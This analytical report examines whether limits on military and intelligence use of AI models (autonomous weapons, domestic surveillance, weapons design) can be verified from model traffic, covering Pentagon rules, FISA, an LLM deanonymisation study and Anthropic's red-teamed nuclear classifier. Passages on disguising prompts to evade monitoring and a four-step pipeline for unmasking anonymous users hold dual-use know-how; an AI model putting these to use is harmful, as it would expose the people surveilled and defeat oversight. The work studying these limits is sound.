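The directive's definitions are more precise. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It is still autonomous if a supervisor is watching and could stop it. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find, track, identify and prioritise potential targets and choose when to fire. Nearly everything in the Maven demonstrations could therefore belong to a semi-autonomous system, as long as an operator selects the targets.

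An operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. This is one of the few distinctions that might appear in a prompt. "Track these five tanks" identifies a specific group, while "find and engage any tank of this type in the valley" leaves the selection to software. But the second instruction breaches no limit if a person reviews each tank before anyone fires.

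Most of what the directive requires happens outside the model's traffic. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waives the review for urgent military need. An assessor could ask for the approval papers, but they would show only that the design allowed human judgement, and an operator may never look at even a well-designed screen. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which presumably include a language model used by an analyst. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* notes that many existing weapons fit several of the Pentagon's definitions, depending on their operating mode. Somebody sets that mode on the weapon, so a model that had supplied a target hours earlier would have no record of the mode.

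The rules may soon change. A presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would require that people can supervise and stop such systems and that the systems record how they selected targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that an internal memo had set deadlines for it. An assessor would need to check which text was in force on the day of a strike.

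### Approval that is only formal

A person can approve a strike without judging whether it is justified. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, raised this problem in Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, citing Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that reportedly used AI to produce very large target lists for a human operator to approve. He accepted that such systems are not strictly autonomous weapons, but argued that they had "automated, essentially, the targeting element". OpenAI's Principles try to address this problem by excluding merely formal judgement.

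There is little public evidence on how carefully people review these recommendations, and most of it concerns speed. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American corps using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what had been possible before.

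A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but staff could still have reviewed each one properly. They had probably prepared many of the first day's targets long before, and several teams can work at once. If 20 people, each working a 12-hour shift, had shared the review of 1,000 targets, they would have had about 14 minutes for each. If only two officers working the same shifts could approve targets, they would have had less than a minute and a half for each. An assessor would need to know how many people could approve a strike and when they did it, neither of which appears in a prompt.

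The Pentagon's best argument is that software can leave more time for judgement. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said that before these tools staff spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. An officer freed from gathering data could plausibly look harder at each target, but commanders can also use the time saved to strike more targets, and the tenfold increase suggests that they used at least some of it that way. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing the quality of judgement, but the exercise it cites compared the cells' performance and staffing, not how often reviewers caught a bad recommendation.

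The critics also offer few measurements. According to Klare, Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, warned that approval could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias, people's tendency to trust what a machine tells them. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that AI was reducing the time available to intervene and that human approval might not be enough to ensure control. These fears are reasonable, but the rate at which reviewers reject recommendations would be better evidence. The military could also put a few no-strike sites into the target list for an exercise and count how many the reviewers notice.

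In the worst known error of the Iran campaign, an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab on 28 February and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that intelligence maps did not show that the building, formerly part of a military base, had become a school, and that the building was put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology, and Klare regards AI's role as unclear. If a model did handle the site, its prompt probably described a military compound, so an assessor reading the prompt would have seen nothing unusual.

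Better wording would not necessarily help. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls "meaningful" human control too vague and proposes "mindful" control, based on deliberate and conscious judgement. This is closer to what people care about but harder to check, because a log can record that an officer had a page open for four minutes but not what the officer was thinking.

### Can a cloud model direct a weapon?

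OpenAI's main answer on weapons is its cloud-only rule, which avoids the question of judgement. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, made the engineering case for the rule in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026). He argues that the main selling point of autonomous drones is that they keep working when the enemy jams their radio links, which requires the model to be on the device. He also calls a large general-purpose model "an extremely poor fit" for directing a weapon. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* also lists the ability to operate without a constant link among the military attractions of autonomy.

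This is convincing for a small drone hunting vehicles at the front. Astral Codex Ten's objection about steering a weapon from the cloud holds only where the data link survives. The objection still has some merit because American forces often fight enemies who can't reliably jam their links, but a language model would be an odd choice for steering a weapon because it is slow and expensive.

It seems more plausible that a cloud model would choose the target and the missile would guide itself. The model would read the latest detections, pick a target and return its coordinates, which other software would pass to the missile. The link to the cloud would matter only before launch, so neither jamming near the target nor a delay of several seconds would make a difference. Under the Pentagon's definition, the whole arrangement would probably be an autonomous weapon system, because once switched on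 it would select and engage targets without further intervention. The directive already provides for weapons that work over networks, since one of its exemptions from senior review covers supervised autonomous weapons located away from the installation they defend.

Barak accepts that OpenAI's models may eventually help people select targets, after very extensive testing. If the military built such a system and later removed the person who selects the targets, the model would still run in the cloud and so still satisfy OpenAI's cloud-only deployment rule. That rule makes a self-contained killer drone very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out autonomous weapons in general. It does at least send the traffic through computers OpenAI controls, where somebody could look for signs that no person was involved.

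### Signs that no person was involved

Timing is probably the most useful sign of an autonomous weapon. People need sleep, and they take at least a few seconds to read a list. If a call reaches the model a fraction of a second after every new sensor detection, day and night, software is sending it. But software also sends calls at that pace when it labels satellite images overnight, warns a base about approaching drones or runs a war game thousands of times.

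Traffic with no human turn, where nobody typed anything between the arrival of the sensor data and the model's final output, is normal for an agent doing any kind of work. It also proves little about whether a person reviewed a target in a system like Maven, where an officer might study a target for an hour on Palantir's screen without leaving any trace in the language model's traffic. The word "approved" in the traffic doesn't prove that an officer approved the target either, since a script can send it.

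The format of an output can suggest that a machine will read it. A weapons system might require fixed fields for latitude, longitude, altitude and time, with no explanation. However, under American doctrine, staff routinely put target data into a form that the attacking system can use, and a commander approves the attack. Rehearsals need the same format, and a supply drop may need a very similar one.

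The strongest single piece of evidence would be a tool call in which the model ordered a launch. But the software receiving the call might hold it until an officer confirmed it, or the launcher might be a simulation.

Several signs together would be more persuasive. Suppose an operational unit's account sends a detection, the model outputs a launch command, and the weapon fires one second later. There are few innocent explanations for this: a test, an exercise, or defence against an incoming missile. But the assessor can't measure the gap without the weapon's firing time, which the military holds. A long gap is much less informative, because ten minutes between the output and the strike might mean that an officer examined the evidence carefully or that the launcher was busy.

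### Checking human control after the fact

Arms-control researchers faced a similar problem with armed drones years before language models were used in war. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, observed that making a remotely controlled weapon fully autonomous might take only a software switch, and the hardware would look the same to an inspector. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, added that inspecting the software would not be enough, even if an army allowed it, because the owner could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

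They propose checking who controlled a weapon in particular attacks, rather than trying to prove what it could do.

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The weapon separately records when it fired.
2. Software computes a *hash* of each recording, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes even one bit of the original. Nobody can reconstruct the recording from the code.
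3. Devices of a known, open design store the codes with the times. The station also sends its code to the weapon, which shows that the two were in contact.
4. The military keeps the recordings. An international body collects only the codes.
5. Months later, when the details no longer matter to the fighting, the body asks for the recordings of certain attacks and checks them against the codes.

The body could check attacks chosen at random or follow up suspicious ones. Altmann suggests looking for reactions that seem too fast for a person, and for swarms that split into more independent groups than any realistic number of operators could control. Armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks, so Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible and regards a lack of political will as the main obstacle. The scheme is still a proposal, and Altmann calls for development,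 testing and a systematic study of how a state might cheat. Weapons that destroy themselves when they attack need a modified version.

The scheme is especially useful for a usage limit because it collects evidence at the point where the deciding fact occurs. A developer could not set it up alone, because the recordings come from the military's consoles and weapons. It would also only partly solve the problem of approval that is merely formal. If an officer saw a target for three seconds and pressed a button, the recordings would be strong evidence that the approval was a formality, but they could not show whether an officer who took three minutes had any reason to fire beyond the machine's recommendation.

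Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians "without relying on machine assessment". A strike on a target that Maven's vision software had found and Claude had ranked would fail that standard unless the officer had examined the raw evidence, no matter how long the officer had looked at the screen. The Pentagon's directive sets no such condition. It lets software find, identify and prioritise targets, provided that an operator selects them.

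## Domestic surveillance: what the record shows

Surveillance may leave no trace outside the computers used for it, and the people being watched often never find out. An assessor therefore depends more heavily on the record than in the case of a strike, which leaves damage at a known place and time that investigators can use to find the person who approved it. The assessor has to work out from the record whose data the model read.

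### The same work on anyone's data

An analyst with 5,000 messages copied from a chat group of 300 people could use a language model to translate them, list every name and phone number, and match that list against a second file, such as airline bookings. The model could also summarise what one member did in March, or rank all 300 by how likely they are to attend the next demonstration. The analyst could type the same requests whether the group met in Lebanon or Michigan.

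According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, older software typically linked two datasets by finding an identifier that appeared in both, such as a name or phone number, and analysts had to sort the information into categories first. A language model can process reports, transcripts and posts without that sorting. It can also start from a trait and look for people who have it. In the article's hypothetical example, an analyst asks who in a dataset is likely to join a protest against ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency.

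If an analyst had typed that, an assessor could fairly easily have identified it as domestic surveillance, because most people who protest against ICE are presumably in the United States. But ranking people by their hostility to a government is also normal intelligence work abroad, and an officer who wanted to hide the purpose could ask for "likely attendees at the events in the attached list".

### Foreign intelligence and the Americans caught in it

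American law gives the government wide freedom to spy on foreigners abroad. But to wiretap someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes, the government generally needs an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that to get one, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

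Two other authorities bring in Americans' messages without a court order for each target. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let agencies require American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of selected foreigners abroad. There were 349,823 such targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target emails somebody in Ohio, the agency gets that email, which officials call *incidental collection*. Executive Order 12333 allows bulk collection abroad with no named target. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* describes a National Security Agency (NSA) programme that recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas, presumably including calls by American tourists, and kept each one for 30 days.

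The case for collecting this material is strong. The HPSCI Minority's *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026), from the Democrats on the House intelligence committee, says Section 702 contributed to 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing. An agency also can't read a foreign spy's email without reading the spy's messages to Americans, which may matter most.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continues under existing court approvals until they run out. The court gave the latest approval on 17 March, so the Brennan Center, a civil-liberties group, expects the surveillance to remain authorised until March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate order for each target. The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the director of the CIA asked Congress in November to restore the law. In *Intelligence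 Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably want reforms. Two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, support renewal before the new Congress sits. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, Sledge (2026) reported that privacy advocates accused them of ignoring the voters. As of 18 November, nobody had settled whether the defence bill would include the renewal.

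If the law is still lapsed next spring, an agency might lawfully obtain one email in February but need an individual order to obtain a similar one in April. A prompt to summarise both emails would look the same as any other, and might not show an assessor when or how the agency got either of them.

### When information counts as "collected"

Under Pentagon rules from 1982, information was "collected" only when an intelligence employee had received it for use in the course of official duties, according to a handbook that The Intercept (2014) reported on. Data that a machine had stored but no employee had received was therefore not yet "collected". In 2013, a senator asked James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, under oath, then added "not wittingly". Within months, documents leaked by the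 NSA contractor Edward Snowden showed that the agency routinely gathered such data. Astral Codex Ten uses this kind of definition to explain Clapper's answer.

The Pentagon has since changed its definition of "collected". The Department of Defense (2016) listed the revision among the key changes in a new manual. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's summary, information is now "collected" when a defence intelligence component receives it. So critics who warn about this word are partly describing an old rule, at least at the Pentagon. The gap between official and ordinary language is now wider for data the government buys.

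### Data the military buys

Phone apps record where their users go, and brokers sell that data. In a 2021 memo, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) told Senator Ron Wyden that it used such data and did not need a warrant. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter* (2018) that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of someone's location history. In the memo, quoted by CyberScoop, the DIA wrote that it "does not construe the Carpenter decision to require a judicial warrant" for buying or using commercial data. The reasoning is that buying data does not force anyone to hand it over.

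The Supreme Court went further on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie*, a case about police who obtained location records from Google after a robbery in Virginia. It held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in records of their phone's location. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) explains that the Court treated obtaining the records as a search and sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable. The privacy principle alone would seem to protect the records however the government got them, but officials can still argue that buying them is different because, in the passage quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the intrusion occurred when the police demanded the information.

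Congress has not stopped agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The House passed a bill in 2024 to ban some of these purchases, but the Senate never took it up, and similar bills are pending. A 2024 policy for the intelligence agencies calls for extra protection for "sensitive" commercial data but lets each agency decide much of what counts as sensitive. In June 2026 President Trump replaced the previous administration's rules on AI in national security with a memorandum that requires respect for civil liberties but does not explain how, an omission that Just Security criticized. For now, the military can buy and analyse Americans' data on a large scale, and mostly regards this as lawful.

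### Three readings of one phrase

Most people would probably use "mass domestic surveillance" for any programme in which the government watches or profiles large numbers of people in the country, whoever supplied the data. The government applies a much narrower legal reading that excludes purchased data and foreign intelligence programmes that incidentally collect data on Americans. The Pentagon relied on this reading when it argued that existing law already bars mass surveillance of Americans and that contracts need no further restriction.

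OpenAI's amended clause, which bars "deliberate" tracking or monitoring of U.S. persons, differs from both. It explicitly covers purchased data, and because it omits the word "mass", tracking a single person can breach it. Here is how four invented uses fare.

| Use | Ordinary reading | Legal reading | OpenAI's amended clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score every American adult's loyalty from purchased location and browsing data | Breach | No breach, on the government's view | Probably a breach |
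| Follow one American organiser's phone for a year in purchased data | No breach, because one person isn't "mass" | No breach, on the government's view | Breach |
| Read a foreign official's emails, including some from 50 Americans | No breach | No breach | Probably no breach |
| Transcribe every call into and out of a foreign country, including Americans' calls | Many people would say breach | Probably no breach | Unclear, because the Americans are "incidental" |

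The loyalty score is Astral Codex Ten's example of a lawful use that Amodei feared. According to the guest post, nothing in the February wording of OpenAI's contract prevented it. The March wording probably does prevent it, because computing the score requires deliberately analysing Americans' data. The Pentagon might still argue that scoring people from files it already holds is neither tracking nor monitoring.

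EPIC, a privacy organisation, interpreted the entire dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as being about running AI over purchased data. If that is right, both sides could promise not to conduct mass domestic surveillance and still disagree about the only programme at issue. OpenAI's staff seem to have been unsure of the law. Katrina Mulligan, its national-security chief, was asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyse commercial data at scale, and she answered that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do this. The Intercept called her answer false and pointed to a declassified report describing purchases of such data.

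### A ban that nobody defined

Anthropic had already run into trouble over the word "surveillance" in 2025. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025), published by the news site Semafor, reported that the company had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law-enforcement agencies and would make no exception for tasks that included surveillance of U.S. citizens. It also limited what the FBI, the Secret Service and ICE could do with Claude. Some contractors could not simply switch to another product, because Claude was the only leading model cleared for certain top-secret settings.

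Two senior officials complained anonymously that Anthropic's policy never defined "domestic surveillance" for law enforcement, and worried that the company enforced it selectively for political reasons. Anthropic declined to comment, so the details come mainly from the officials. A source for Gizmodo confirmed the general account, that agencies used Claude for national-security work such as cybersecurity while the policy restricted uses related to domestic surveillance.

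Without a definition, outsiders could not test the charge of political bias. Anthropic seems to have set its limits partly by customer, since the report attributed the limits on those agencies to their surveillance work. Such a rule is easy to check because a developer normally knows who its customers are. However, it can prevent an FBI translator from translating a harmless document, and it does not prevent the same protest search at an agency that isn't on the list.

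Albergotti objected more broadly that Microsoft doesn't ask whether a government customer uses Excel to track weapons or pencils. The comparison works better for stock-keeping than for surveillance, because Excel can't read a month of private messages and report who sounds disloyal.

### Whose data is it?

Even with an agreed definition, the assessor has to establish whether the people in the data are Americans. Names are a weak clue in a country of immigrants, and language is too, since people write Arabic in Michigan and English in Lagos. Location is a better clue, but an American on holiday in Rome is still a U.S. person.

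The DIA's handling of purchased phone location data shows the value and limits of sorting data by location. Nextgov's *DIA Skips Warrants for U.S. Phone Location Data* (2021) reported that another agency bought the data with the DIA's money and that it arrived unsorted by country. The DIA then filtered the points inside the United States into a separate database. Analysts needed permission to search that database and had received it five times in two and a half years. This is a serious safeguard, but it depends on where a phone was, so it covers a French tourist's visit to New York but not an American student's year in Paris.

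Many prompts would contain neither a name nor a nationality. Purchased location data can identify each phone by a code, and the customer's software can replace other identifiers with codes before the model reads anything. Intelligence reports also hide Americans' names, usually behind a label such as "USP1", which helps an assessor by marking the person as a U.S. person. An analyst who wants the name has to file a request, and the agency that wrote the report logs its decision. Just Security warns that a model asked to analyse a set of reports could work out who USP1 is without any request and without leaving an obvious record.

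The analyst may not know whose data it is either. Section 702 requires only a reasonable belief that the target is a foreigner abroad. Agencies may know even less about data they buy. Baumohl (2023), also of EPIC, summarised a declassified report that found the intelligence agencies did not know how much commercial data they were collecting, what types it included or what they were doing with it. An agency might therefore be unable to tell an assessor whether a file contained Americans' data.

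### Recovering a name from ordinary writing

Removing names does not necessarily make people anonymous. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models can identify people from what they write. They began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities were known because they had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and usernames. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It correctly identified 226 (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times.

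The team also tested the agent on real anonymised interviews, partly redacted, with scientists about their use of AI. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. The researchers had to check these matches by hand and could not be certain of them.

To test larger numbers, they built a process with four steps.

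1. A model extracts identifying details from each person's text, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, arranged so that similar people get similar numbers, and finds the closest candidates.
3. A model compares those candidates and chooses one, or none.
4. The process scores its confidence in each match and gives an answer only above a set threshold.

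The researchers gave the system 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At a threshold where 99% of its answers were right, it found the correct account for 45.1% of the people. The numerical search alone found 4.4%, and a version of an older statistical method found 0.1%.

Other data was much harder to match. When the team split Reddit users' film discussions into two halves and tried to reunite them, the process matched only 2.8% of users at the same standard of accuracy. The match rate rose with the number of films a user had mentioned in both halves. At a looser threshold, where 90% of answers were right, it was 3.1% for users with one shared film and 48.1% for those with ten or more.

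These figures probably overstate the danger to careful people, as the researchers acknowledge, because someone who links to a LinkedIn page isn't hiding. They also cite a study in which models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions. Intelligence reports may be more like those decisions than like forum posts, so the warning about USP1 is plausible but goes beyond the evidence. But the models are about a year old, and newer ones are probably better at identifying people.

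The low cost is perhaps the most worrying result. Each attempt by the web-searching agent cost between $1 and $4. According to Just Security, the U.S. Army used some 1,500 agents during the Vietnam War in a programme that kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. At the experiment's prices, trying to identify 100,000 forum users would cost at most $400,000.

Lermen and colleagues doubt that developers can block this, because the process consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which all look harmless. To find out whether a file of coded records belonged to Americans, an assessor might also have to identify the people in it, which is what the usage limit is supposed to prevent.

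### One location file, two inquiries

Location data can reveal even more than text. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which four records of where and when a person was were enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile-phone dataset. Matching such data to online accounts is therefore an obvious task for an intelligence office.

Suppose an analyst at an army base has a file from a data broker showing the movements of 60,000 phones near the base in May, with each phone identified by a code. The analyst also has a list of 200 social-media accounts whose posts mention times and places, and wants to know which phone belongs to each account holder.

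In a permitted counter-intelligence inquiry, an analyst has legal authority to investigate a foreign intelligence service that seems to be using certain accounts to approach soldiers. The suspected users are foreign officers visiting the area. In the forbidden case, the accounts belong to Americans who demonstrated outside the gate, and a commander wants to know who they are.

| Line of the record | Counter-intelligence inquiry | Monitoring of protesters | Does it differ? |
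|---|---|---|---|
| User's account and time | An analyst, on a weekday morning | The same | No |
| Standing instructions to the model | Match records and score each match | The same | No |
| Prompt | "Find the phone that best fits each account." | The same | No |
| Location file | 60,000 coded phones | The same | No |
| Usernames on the list | 200 usernames | 200 other usernames | Yes, but they don't show nationality |
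| Posts on the list | Offers of paid "consulting" to soldiers | Slogans, meeting points and offers of lifts | **Yes, clearly** |
| Tool calls | Search for phones near a place at a given time | The same search | Only in the places and times |
| Output | Pairs of usernames and phone codes, with scores | The same format | Only in the pairs and scores |
| Follow-up prompt | "Where do the matched phones spend the night?" | The same | No |

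The posts are the assessor's best evidence. The places and times in the tool calls could also help if a check against the news showed that they matched a march. But the analyst could remove the posts by having another program reduce each one to a place and a time before the model saw it. The posts can also mislead, because the permitted inquiry would be full of slogans too if the foreign service were running fake protest accounts.

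The model is no better placed than the assessor to judge. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, Barak imagines AI agents doing the work of the American tax authority. An agent ordered to audit someone might not know that the person was chosen for political reasons, whereas a human employee could learn this from the news. Barak hopes that mass surveillance will be easier to catch because of its scale, but this case involves only 200 accounts in a single session.

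The permitted inquiry can also become a forbidden one. Suppose the analyst discovers that one of the accounts belongs to an American sergeant whom the foreign service has recruited. *DoD 5240.1-R* (1982), a Department of Defense regulation that has since been largely replaced, defined a counter-intelligence investigation as one into whether a particular U.S. person is acting for a foreign power, so following the sergeant would clearly qualify. The analyst could keep asking where the sergeant's phone is overnight, in the same words as before the discovery. But using OpenAI's model to follow the phone through purchased data would also be deliberate tracking of a U.S. person, and the published clause contains no express exception for spies.

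## Weapons work: what the record shows

An assessor can usually recognize a request for help designing a nuclear weapon, because the record shows the subject of a technical question. The record seldom shows whether a stranger is American or whether an officer approved a strike, so reading it should work better for weapons work than for surveillance or targeting. How much better depends on the type of weapon, and even more on the customer.

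### What the text gives away

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid their ordinary customers almost all weapons work. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). Under Anthropic's more detailed rules, customers may not "develop, produce, modify, design, or test weapons", and examples of forbidden nuclear work include enrichment and the design of a device.

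An assessor can apply these rules most easily to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Hardly anyone outside a weapons programme needs the detailed design of a nuclear device or a recipe for a nerve agent, so an assessor can judge an ordinary customer's use by the request alone. The general subject isn't enough to judge by, since hospitals use radioactive isotopes and drug companies handle very toxic chemicals. But specialists can say roughly where ordinary science ends and weapon-making begins, and software can learn from their examples.

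Conventional weapons have no comparable boundary, because other fields use the same engineering. Someone who asks why a rocket motor cracks in cold weather may be designing a missile, maintaining an old one or launching a satellite. How much blast a concrete wall can withstand matters to someone choosing a bomb or building an embassy. Jamming drones and building them both require knowing how they navigate.

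Many prompts would still reveal conventional weapons work, because engineers tend to name the product and paste in its documents. A user who wanted to hide the purpose could leave those out and still get a useful answer. Someone seeking the design of a nuclear device couldn't hide it this way, because they would have to ask for the incriminating information itself.

### The nuclear classifier

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for American nuclear warheads. The classifier is meant to flag conversations that suggest someone is trying to develop a nuclear weapon, but not those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

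NNSA and Anthropic could not show each other their best evidence, because much of what NNSA knows about worrying questions is secret and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They worked around this in four steps.

1. NNSA staff spent a year "red teaming" Claude in a secure environment, which means that they deliberately tried to get dangerous answers out of it.
2. NNSA used what it learned to write a list of warning signs, at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's staff read it.
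3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that works in real time.
4. Anthropic generated artificial test prompts from NNSA's examples, some concerning and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them. NNSA checked the scores against the expected labels, and the partners refined the classifier and repeated the test.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

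These are good results from a small test. Every mistake was a concerning prompt that the classifier missed, so the percentages imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. In a set of 300, that would leave only about 81 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless prompts would have roughly a one-in-five chance of flagging none of those 81. That error rate would be a serious problem on real traffic, where nearly everything is harmless. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the final figures come from fresh prompts or from ones already used to refine the classifier.

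Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of real Claude traffic, which it found "more complex and surprising" than the artificial prompts. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations that were only about those events. *Hierarchical summarization*, which reviews several flagged conversations together, corrected this. Anthropic credits the added context. Viewed together, a burst of similar questions about the same headlines presumably looks like public curiosity.

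The announcement says that the classifier performed well on real traffic but gives no recall or false-positive rate for it. Recall would be particularly hard to measure on real traffic because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed. Developers also have a reason to publish little about such tools, since the details could help someone make a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body with which Anthropic planned to share its approach, releases material from its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* only after experts have considered that risk. This caution is sensible, but it leaves outsiders with few figures to check.

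Anthropic's example of a real success for the classifier involved some of its own red teamers, who didn't know it was running. They sent Claude deliberately alarming prompts, and the classifier correctly flagged the content. But the red teamers were doing their jobs, and Anthropic's usage policy forbids provoking harmful outputs only "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Anthropic could tell that this use was permitted because it knew who the users were.

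### When the customer designs weapons

A week after the classifier's announcement, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. Los Alamos shares the machine with the two other NNSA weapons laboratories. The lab said the uses include studying how plutonium ages. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), the model has access to some of the country's most sensitive scientific data on nuclear weapons.

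Designing weapons is part of this customer's lawful work. Los Alamos National Laboratory lists among its tasks the "design, production, and certification of current and future nuclear weapons". The laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (August 2026) calls for a national initiative that would use AI to speed up "all aspects of the weapons design, experiment, and production phases". The Energy Department has similar plans. Seven of the 26 challenges it has set for its Genesis Mission, an AI research programme, concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. One of the seven is meant to improve the handover from warhead designers to the people who build the warheads.

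Suppose staff at a weapons laboratory asked a language model 1,000 questions about warhead design in a week, all for authorised projects. If the classifier did as well as in its test, it would flag about 948. Each flag would identify the content correctly, but all 948 would be false positives because none of the questions broke a usage limit. If one physicist was also collecting material to sell to a foreign government, those questions would be among the flags and would look like the rest.

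The classifier might also miss weapons work that has no obvious nuclear content. In June NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle developed with AI and 3D printing to get from design to flight more quickly and cheaply. Questions about the structure of such a vehicle would probably resemble those a civilian rocket company would ask.

The obvious solution is to let approved customers ask, as developers already do in biology. OpenAI has given selected government and allied partners working on public health and biodefence access to its GPT-Rosalind model. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets users apply for less restrictive safeguards. Anthropic also warns in its policy that being blocked by a safeguard "does not by itself indicate a violation", thereby admitting that recognising the content and establishing a breach are separate tasks.

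Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) noted that it can be hard to tell from a chat whether the user is a legitimate nuclear researcher or someone trying to build a bomb. Inside a weapons laboratory, one person could be both. Approving users works well against strangers, but it does little about such an insider, who has both an account and a plausible reason to ask.

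The classifier would still be useful where the permission is narrow. A biodefence team has no approved reason to ask about warheads, so a flag on its account would justify a telephone call. A question can also be suspicious because of the network it was sent on. NNSA (2026) has set up a cloud with Amazon Web Services for secret "Restricted Data", a legal category that includes the design of nuclear weapons. A detailed design question on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, would therefore be suspicious even from a qualified weapons designer, who should have used a different system.

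### Which developers forbid weapons design to governments

An assessor also needs to know whether the customer has agreed to any limit on weapons design. Axios reported in February 2026 that the Pentagon wanted to be able to use models for "all lawful purposes", including weapons development. The developers' public statements suggest that it has mostly got what it wanted.

When Anthropic first made exceptions for intelligence agencies, it kept its ban on weapons design, but by February it was defending a much narrower restriction. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Pentagon Talks Snag on AI Surveillance, Weapons* (2026) reported that the company wanted to stop Claude from being used "to develop weapons that can be deployed without a human involved".

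The word "develop" matters there because an engineer could breach a ban on developing such weapons years before anyone fired one, whereas nobody can breach a ban on using them until they are in the field. The record might contain a specification stating that no operator approves the targets. But many weapons have more than one operating mode, so even the specification might not settle whether the engineer breached the ban.

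OpenAI's ordinary policy lets it make exceptions for national-security partners case by case. Neither the three restrictions it announced for the Pentagon nor the list of unsupported uses in OpenAI's Principles covers weapons design as such. Judging by the published wording, a missile designer with an approved account would break none of these limits by asking for help with a new missile, provided that people keep appropriate control over the missile's use.

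Google's deal with the Pentagon allows "all lawful use", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google also reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. OpenAI could therefore keep a weapons classifier running even for a customer that had never agreed to a ban. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to Google's.

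### The general purpose criterion

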